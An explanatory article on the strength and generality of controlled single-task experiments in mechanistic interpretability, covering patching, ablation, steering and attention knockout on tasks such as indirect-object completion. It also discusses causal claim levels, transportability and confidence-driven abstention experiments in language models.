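# Strength and generality of controlled single-task experiments in mechanistic interpretability

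## How researchers intervene inside a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining and changing its internal states. Behavioural testing, which is more common, only records which outputs follow which inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that mechanistic analysis offers the strongest claims of any kind of interpretability work, but that it is resource-intensive and often incomplete.

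Much of this work studies one narrow task at a time. A researcher writes a set of closely matched prompts, changes one thing inside the model, and measures the effect on the answer. Such an experiment can have high inferential strength, meaning that it rules out other explanations of the observed effect. Inferential strength is separate from generality, which is how far the finding holds beyond the prompts, task and model the researcher used.

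### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in these studies are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. All further processing is arithmetic. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input.

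The computation runs through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model of about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other, has 12 of them. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this:

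residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Layers only add to the residual stream, so its final value is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore sensibly ask how much one component contributed to an answer.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one, then copies a weighted mixture of their information into the residual stream at the current position. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

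In each layer of GPT-2, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block follows the attention heads. It transforms the information at each position separately, so the name "Mary" early in a sentence can influence the prediction at the end only if some attention head carries the information across. Several studies link MLP blocks to the recall of facts.

At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

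### The indirect object task

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022; usually cited by its 2023 publication date) made completing such sentences a standard task for interpretability research. In this field, a task is a behaviour that researchers choose and represent by a set of prompts with correct answers. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

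*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) still used the task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and partly because the experimenter controls everything that varies between prompts.

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing one, here Mary's minus John's. A positive value means that the model gives Mary the higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences in GPT-2 small. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but this test is lenient because it ignores every other word the model might produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored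 GPT-2 small on what it generated for the benchmark's own set of such sentences, and the model was right 92% of the time.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary", instead of tracking the probability of "Mary", removes effects the researcher does not care about. For example, some components raise the logits of all names because a name is what should come next. These components raise "Mary" and "John" alike, so the difference does not change. However, the difference can also increase when an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

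### Four interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal activation, made to see how the output changes. Four kinds of intervention account for most of the experiments.

#### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. It takes two prompts and three runs. The clean prompt is the sentence above, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt differs in one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the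 computation proceeds as normal.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. With one head patched, it is 2.0. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

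So the patch restored 75% of the effect of changing that one word. A head in a late layer passes on what earlier components have computed, so patching one of those components might also restore 75%. The percentages for different components therefore need not add up to 100%, and the 75% is not this head's share of the computation.

A researcher can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs the clean activations to keep the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore it.

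The components that patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt identifies components that deal with the language. Patching will not reveal a component that does the same thing for both prompts, however important it is.

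The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. Some early studies added random noise to the numbers for the key tokens instead of swapping in another word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the indirect object task. One head in the model's first layer, which the original study had found to help, appeared to harm performance under noise but not with swapped names. They tentatively suggest that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text would not produce, where its components stop working as they usually do, and they recommend swapping words. Even with well-matched prompts, patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses this gap mathematically for idealised cases.

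#### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. If the ablated model performs worse on the task than the intact one, the model was using the component, directly or indirectly.

Setting an activation to zero is an obvious choice but often a poor one, because later components may rely on the activation having its typical size. Zeroing it can then disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to replacing activations with averages. They averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name repeats, which the task depends on.

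Ablation is less precise than patching because it can disturb all the information a component carries, while a patch changes only what differs between two chosen prompts.

#### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, usually in the residual stream, to push the model's behaviour one way:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Researchers often get the direction by averaging the activations over prompts of one kind and subtracting the average over prompts of another. To study refusal, for instance, they have used requests that a model refuses and matched requests that it answers. They can then run the same prompt at several values of α, including zero, to see whether the behaviour they are studying increases with α.

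Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but warn against taking it as an explanation of how the model normally produces that behaviour. Steering may affect several things at once, or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

#### Attention blocking

In attention blocking, the researcher zeroes the attention weights from one token position to another in chosen layers, so that no head in those layers can carry information directly between the two positions.

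Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2 on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's original answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The paper distinguishes knockout, which shows where information travels, from patching, which helps to find where it is located.

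Blocking a connection changes the model's computation, so it might impair performance whichever connection is blocked. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore includes controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. A block that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because information about the subject may already have spread to other positions in earlier layers.

### Circuits and faithfulness

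Researchers can combine the results of interventions on single components into an account of a whole behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out that behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes, and its core has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to turn attention at the end of the sentence away from "John". The "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

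When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Two further heads consistently pushed the output away from the correct answer. Their account covers only attention. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what those blocks contribute.

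To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with all its components ablated. The formula has the same form as the patching formula. The empty circuit takes the place of the corrupted run, the full model that of the clean run, and the score is how much of the gap between them the circuit recovers.

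A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that scores can fall outside this range. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that make the right answer less likely may do better than the full model.

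The 87% usually quoted for the indirect object circuit comes from a slightly different calculation. With the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a score for the empty circuit, so their percentage equals the ratio above only if that score is zero. They also did not ablate the MLP blocks. Faithfulness scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same task and model.

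### What a result can be valid for

Experimental scientists have terms for the different ways in which a study can fall short, and three of them fit this work well.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study justifies a causal claim about the conditions it tested. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of prompts on which the model scored the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. To test whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they also tried one that mentioned John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%. This control justifies attributing the increase to the repetition of Mary's name.

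Construct validity is the degree to which what a researcher measured or changed matches its label. The indirect object circuit contains "induction heads", a type of head that earlier work had named for continuing repeated patterns by raising the score of B after A B … A. In this circuit, their output instead signals where the repeated name first occurred. The label was accurate for the inputs it was based on, but it does not describe the heads' role here. Labels such as "confidence", which recent experiments modelled on psychology have investigated, could mislead in the same way.

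External validity is how well a study's conclusion applies to conditions the study did not test. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for recalling which object is in which box, and its faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object listed instead of the first.

That is a failure across versions of one task, which share a question and an answer rule but differ in wording, length, order or subject matter. In practice a task exists only as a set of prompts, so anyone who refers to "the circuit for indirect objects" is already generalising from 15 templates to every sentence someone might count as the same task.

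A finding may also fail to generalize to other tasks. Heads that copy names might serve many behaviours or just this one, and experiments on indirect objects alone cannot show which. Results can also differ between models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of them, however, did not attend to the two names, and the researchers took this as a sign that the larger model does something more complicated. A finding may hold up well in one of these respects and badly in another, so each needs its own test.

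Researchers disagree about how much this should limit what they claim. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching relies on a particular distribution of prompts and doesn't show how the model behaves outside it. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful, comparing their circuit to the model organisms of biology, species that scientists study closely to learn about others. Psychologists have also long disagreed about what a tightly controlled result on one task entitles a researcher to claim.

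## What one controlled intervention can establish

Whether a controlled result supports a claim depends on the kind of claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next.

### Three levels of claim

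An association claim is that two things vary together. Suppose a researcher records the activations in one layer while a model reads many requests, some of which it refuses, and then trains a probe (a simple classifier) to predict refusal from those activations. If the probe does well on new requests, refusal is decodable from that layer. Knowing the activations h changes the probability of the outcome y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). This does not show that the model uses the information, because the researcher has not changed anything inside the model. Hostile wording, for example, might affect both the activations and the refusal through an earlier layer.

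An intervention claim is that changing one thing changes the other. Here the researcher replaces the activations with chosen values h′ and checks whether the model refuses more or less often. Pearl writes this as p(y | do(h = h′)), the probability of refusal when someone sets the activations rather than observes them. Patching, ablation, steering and attention blocking all provide this kind of evidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, it supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not justify calling the place "the refusal mechanism" or expecting the same effect on a new kind of prompt.

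A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a model that answered a harmful request would have refused the same request if one activation had been different. Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer from the observed run whatever determined its outcome, change the one variable, and then compute the result with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are intervention results described in stronger language.

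A network computes a fixed function of its input and weights, so rerunning a prompt with different activations in layer 5 shows what the model would have output with those activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats networks this way, as causal models with no random element. A question is harder to answer when it contains a label, such as whether the model would have refused if it had "recognised the request as harmful". Someone then has to decide which activations count as recognising harm and which must stay the same, and rerunning the model can't settle that. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching gives a true counterfactual.

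Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. Joshi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to compare claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could be read at a higher level than the method supports. In 12.4%, the gap was two levels, as when someone trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept. Seven language models rated the same claims and agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 53.5% falls to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. These figures don't measure how many of the findings are wrong.

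### Running the same input twice

A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, change one activation in the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Nothing carries over from the first run unless someone feeds the earlier text back in. A person who is asked the same question twice remembers the first time, and so is not in exactly the same state of mind. Many psychology experiments therefore compare groups of people and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike on average.

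Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point in the computation. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting networks with weather, brains and economies, which nobody can measure or manipulate so precisely.

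Running each prompt twice also makes small effects visible. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Logit difference, intact model | Logit difference, one head ablated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The prompts differ from one another by up to 4.0, while the ablation changes each by about 0.5. If the researcher had tested the intact model on one set of three prompts and the ablated model on another, the difference in difficulty between the sets could easily have hidden the effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), a mathematical treatment of such measurements, justifies pairing the two runs on the grounds that it can cancel the variation they share.

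Even with this control, a researcher who overwrites a list of several hundred numbers learns that overwriting them had an effect, but not which of the things those numbers represent caused it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that people can know every number in a network and still not understand how it works.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers call patching from the clean run into the corrupted one "denoising" and treat it as a test of sufficiency. The reverse is "noising", a test of necessity. These labels are now standard enough that *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses them to name its patching modes.

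Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple made-up circuit why a researcher needs both tests. Components A and B feed into component C, which affects the output. The results of patching A alone depend on how C combines its inputs:

| Test on A alone | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising (is A sufficient?) | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Noising (is A necessary?) | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

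If component C needs input from both A and B, someone who only uses denoising will conclude that A is irrelevant. If input from either one is enough, someone who only uses noising will draw the same wrong conclusion. Both arrangements can occur in transformers. A head that uses an earlier head's output resembles the first, and heads that can replace one another resemble the second.

A positive result can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer. But the neuron's clean value already depends on what the head copied, so the test doesn't show that the neuron produces the answer by itself. In an extreme case, copying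 the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer would restore any next-word prediction perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model computed it.

Evidence that a component is necessary is also weak, because the component may perform only a small part of the computation or do something that nearly every task requires. The second possibility is a particular concern with ablation because it is less selective than patching.

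Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions as a practical step. They add that a component that passes both tests may not be the only one that could produce the behaviour.

### Causal relevance and causal role

A component can pass both tests without anyone knowing what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. The distinction is one of the principles they draw from the history of neuroscience.

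Every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement. Zhang and Nanda found that an attention head may seem to help under one way of corrupting the prompt but seem to do harm under another.

**Principle 1** is to treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex excluded every neuron that was individually selective for certain information about a task, and could still decode that information from the combined activity of the remaining neurons. Anyone who looked only for selective neurons would have missed the information in the others.

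**Principle 2** is to separate information that is present in a system from information the system uses. Decoding can show that information is associated with activity, but testing whether the system uses it takes an intervention. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

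**Principle 3** distinguishes relevance from role. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's singing. Permanently destroying the same region also impairs singing, but the singing then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream of the region. The immediate effect is therefore real but poor evidence of what the region itself contributes.

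Their remedy is to state what operation the component is supposed to perform and to derive predictions that would not follow from a rival account. These might specify where and when an effect should appear, or which downstream quantities should stay the same.

The indirect object task offers a simple case, because Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change its prompts. Consider three sentence openings:

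| Prompt | Correct answer | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | First name |
| Corrupted, version 1: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | John | Second name |
| Corrupted, version 2: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | John | First name |

Suppose that copying a head's clean activation into version 1 restores the answer "Mary". The head may carry the name "Mary", or only the information that the answer is the first name. Both accounts predict this result, because the name and its position both differ between the clean prompt and version 1. In version 2, only the name differs from the clean prompt. Patching the head there should push the output towards "Mary" if the head carries the name, but should have no effect if it carries only the position. Repeating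 the intervention on a well-chosen second prompt can therefore distinguish between two possible roles for the head that the first patch could not.

**Principle 4** is that we can know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor-planning area are active on both sides of its brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experimenters could not have established by silencing only one side.

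Principle 5 is to repeat the analysis under other conditions and look for what stays the same. This may not be what the researcher started with. For instance, an algorithm may persist while the heads that carry it out change, in which case the researcher has to return to Principle 1 and reconsider the unit of explanation.

Hu and colleagues report no new experiment, so their case rests on these precedents. They don't expect a single study to address every principle.

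### Testing a stated algorithm

In Geiger and colleagues' method for testing claims about what a network computes, the researcher writes down an algorithm and specifies which activations correspond to each of its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to corresponding results.

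One example is a small network that takes two pairs of shapes as input. It should answer True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether those two results agree. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, so a network could also get every answer right by memorising a list, and its answers alone would not show which method it used.

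An interchange intervention can reveal it. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input, but sets the activations for one variable to the values they take on a different "source" input. This is activation patching with a specific prediction attached:

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
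| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with the result for the second pair taken from the source | True | True | True |

The correct answer to both inputs is False. If the patched activations carried only the network's final answer, the output would stay False. If the network follows the algorithm, the output will switch to True, so a switch is good evidence that those activations carry the result for the second pair.

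Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With 81 inputs, there are 6,561 base-source pairs. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues first applied the test to a network they had built by hand to follow the algorithm, and the network matched every prediction. When they tested a network trained on the task, they could not tell from the weights whether it followed the algorithm, but a search over combinations of its activations found a correspondence under which it did.

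This standard is stricter than the faithfulness score used for circuits, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match.

A related method instead makes changes that should not affect performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that reads three numbers and, according to a hypothesis, checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. One component supposedly checks the first number. If so, its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis should be replaceable with its value on a random input. The researcher simultaneously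 makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits and checks whether the model still performs as well.

To test the claim that a component carries no relevant information, Redwood Research prefers to replace its values with those from other inputs rather than with an average. Averaging also removes the component's normal variation, which later parts of the model may depend on. Redwood Research concedes that some incorrect hypotheses would still pass the test.

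Both methods depend on a person thinking of the right hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, since someone who tests the wrong correspondence may miss a causal structure. A high score also covers only the inputs tested. This matters little when there are 81 possible inputs, but nobody can test every sentence a language model might receive.

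### Why an average effect depends on its prompts

Most of these experiments end in an average over prompts. Erramilli makes this explicit by defining the effect of an intervention as

effect = average over prompts of (output with the change − output without it) / size of the change

The prompts come from a stated distribution, and both that distribution and the size of the change are part of what the number means.

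Suppose that an intervention raises the logit difference by 2.0 on prompts of type A and by 0.2 on prompts of type B. (These numbers are also invented.) Two researchers apply the same intervention to the same model:

| Prompt set | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% type A, 10% type B | 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 1.82 |
| 10% type A, 90% type B | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.38 |

One will report an effect almost five times as large as the other's. Neither has made a mistake, and both could repeat their experiment and get the same result. More prompts from the same mix would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together. An average can even be zero when the effect is strong, for example if it is +2.0 on half the prompts and −2.0 on the rest.

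The size of the change matters for a similar reason. In one of Erramilli's tests, estimates based on tiny changes explained about 82% of the variation in the effects of larger changes. Multiplying all the estimates by a single fitted number raised this to 96%, but Erramilli also describes cases in which components interact and no such simple correction is enough.

### Reweighting for a new set of prompts

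If the two researchers report the effect for each type of prompt, anyone can calculate the average effect for a third mix. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when an experimental result from one population justifies a conclusion like this about another population, where nobody has run the experiment. They call this problem transportability.

In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If they know the effect at each age, they can weight the results by New York's ages:

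P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all age groups. The first term on the right comes from the trial in Los Angeles, and the second only requires counting people in New York. For prompts, z is the type of prompt, and the same weighting gives

effect on the new set = sum over types of (effect on that type × share of that type in the new set)

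For a mix of 50% type A and 50% type B, this is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1.

The formula requires the types to capture everything that differs between the two sets and changes the effect. More exactly, given a prompt's type and the intervention, knowing which set the prompt came from must give no further information about the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call variables that meet this condition "S-admissible", where S stands for the factors that make the populations differ.

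They replace age with language proficiency to show how the condition can fail. Proficiency does not affect how people respond to the treatment, but it varies with age, which does. If people in New York simply learn the language younger, they will be younger than equally proficient people in Los Angeles, and weighting by proficiency will give the wrong answer. Data on proficiency alone cannot show whether this has happened.

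Something similar could easily happen with prompts. Suppose the effect depends on how many names a prompt contains, and is 2.0 with two names and 0.2 with four. The researcher doesn't know this and sorts the prompts by length. In the experiment, 90% of short prompts and 10% of long ones have two names, and the rest have four. The researcher therefore measures an effect of 1.82 for short prompts and 0.38 for long ones. Now suppose a new set is half short and half long, but every prompt has four names. Reweighting by length predicts an effect of 1.10, but the true effect is 0.2.

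The researcher must also sort prompts by a property that the intervention cannot change, such as length. Whether the model answers correctly after the patch is unsuitable because the patch can change it. Pearl and Bareinboim give a parallel medical example in which z is a biological marker that the treatment changes, so the simple formula no longer holds.

Earlier writing on external validity mostly lists things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their formula states the assumption explicitly but cannot show that it is true. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools, and they leave open whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit to a model will generalise to.

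With a language model, unlike a city, a researcher who has the new prompts and access to the model's activations can usually run the intervention on those prompts directly, which is more reliable than reweighting. The reweighting formula is mainly useful when the new prompts are unavailable or too numerous to test, such as everything users might type next year.

The formula can't estimate the effect of a factor that the experimenter held constant, however precise the measurements are. If every prompt is in English, the researcher has no measured effect of French to include in the sum. Likewise, Rai and colleagues' prompts about the first object in a list contained no information about the eighth. Holding a factor constant rules it out as the cause of a difference between two runs, but it also means the researcher has no evidence about what happens when that factor changes.

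## Controlled experiments on confidence, modelled on psychology

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own answer is correct. Animals cannot report their confidence, so researchers have studied it by letting an animal either take a test, with a reward for a right answer, or decline it. An animal that mostly declines the tests it would have failed seems to be using some internal sense of how likely it is to succeed.

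Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and several co-authors have adapted this approach to language models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let models decline to answer factual questions and tested whether internal confidence drives that choice. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated how a model produces a confidence rating when someone asks for one. Both groups borrowed heavily from the design of experiments on people and animals:

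| Design feature | Example from the confidence experiments | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Measure taken before the decision | Measuring confidence on each question before offering the option to abstain | The decision affecting the measure |
| Matched trials | Comparing high- and low-confidence trials with a similar mix of chosen answers | Mistaking a preference for one answer for confidence |
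| Within-item baseline | Comparing each question under steering with the same question without it | Some questions being harder than others |
| Control position | Repeating an intervention one token later in the prompt | Any disturbance having the same effect |
| Graded doses | Steering at four strengths in each direction | An effect that depends on one lucky setting |
| Mediation analysis | Estimating how much of steering's effect passes through confidence | Assuming a route from the total effect alone |
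| Rival hypotheses | Working out where steering should succeed under each of two accounts | A result that both accounts predict |

### The abstention experiment

Each question in the abstention experiment has four possible answers, one of them correct. Kumaran and colleagues took the questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and used 1,000 for the main experiments. They report results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters.

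#### Phase 1: no option to abstain

The model first chooses an answer by outputting that answer's number. Because the number is a single token, the softmax gives a probability for each answer, and the probability of the chosen answer measures the model's confidence.

The raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the logits by a constant τ before applying softmax:

probabilities = softmax(logits / τ)

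They picked τ on a separate set of 1,000 questions so that confidence would match accuracy. For example, about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. For Gemma, τ was 5.1. Dividing by τ makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

In a separate run, each model received the question with its own answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This rating is called verbal confidence.

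#### Phase 2: free to abstain

The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and told it to choose "5" if it saw none, though every question had a correct answer. Gemma abstained on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-4o on 56.6%.

To see whether Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention in Phase 2, they fitted the equation

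P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, with the answers in varying orders. For Gemma, β_C was −5.57, which means that each extra 0.1 of confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 43%. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty, of the question's topic and wording, or of how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text.

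Even so, confidence left much of the behaviour unpredicted. Pseudo-R² measures how well the equation fits, from 0 (the predictors are useless) to 1 (they predict perfectly). It was 0.106 for GPT-4o with confidence alone and 0.084 for Gemma with confidence and difficulty together. These results also show only an association, not that confidence causes the behaviour.

#### Phase 3: steering

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma. They recorded its residual stream at the last token of Phase 2 prompts, using questions they would not test later. For each question that Gemma answered correctly, they calculated a margin:

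margin = P(best answer) − P(abstain)

They selected 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest. No answer number made up more than 28% of either group. They computed the steering direction by subtracting the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's. Because Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, the direction could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

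The researchers scaled this direction to 3% of the residual stream's typical size, multiplied it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time. They tested it on 500 new questions. These are the averages for layers 30–40 of Gemma's 62:

| Steering | Questions on which Gemma abstained | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
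| None | About 28% | – |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0% between the strongest steering in opposite directions. Compared with no steering, the strongest steering raised abstention by about 38 percentage points one way and lowered it by about 21 the other way.

General disruption probably doesn't explain the effect, because it would not raise abstention in one direction and lower it in the other, and the effect grew steadily with the strength of the intervention. However, the experiment compared a direction with its reverse, not with an unrelated direction of the same size.

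#### Mediation analysis

Psychologists use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. A course on sleep habits, for instance, might improve exam results partly by adding hours of sleep. The researcher estimates how much the course changes hours of sleep (a) and how strongly hours of sleep predict exam results among people given the same treatment (b). The indirect effect, which is the part that passes through sleep, is a × b.

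Kumaran and colleagues considered two routes from steering to abstention:

- **Confidence shift:** the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
- **Policy shift:** the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. To measure it, they fitted one curve relating the best answer's probability to abstention without steering and another with steering, and took the gap between the curves.

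The total effect of steering was −0.82, in units of log-odds per unit of steering strength. It divided as follows:

| Route | Effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither (direct effect) | −0.32 | 39% |

The shares add up to about 132%, because indirect and direct effects don't sum to the total in an equation of this form. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the relative sizes are still meaningful. They also add the first two shares and report that the two routes account for 93.3% of the effect, which could wrongly suggest that only 7% is left over.

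Adjusting for question difficulty raised the confidence shift's share slightly, to 71.0%. A more basic limitation is that the researchers set the steering strength but only observed the confidence shift. Calling the shift a cause of abstention therefore assumes that nothing else affected both.

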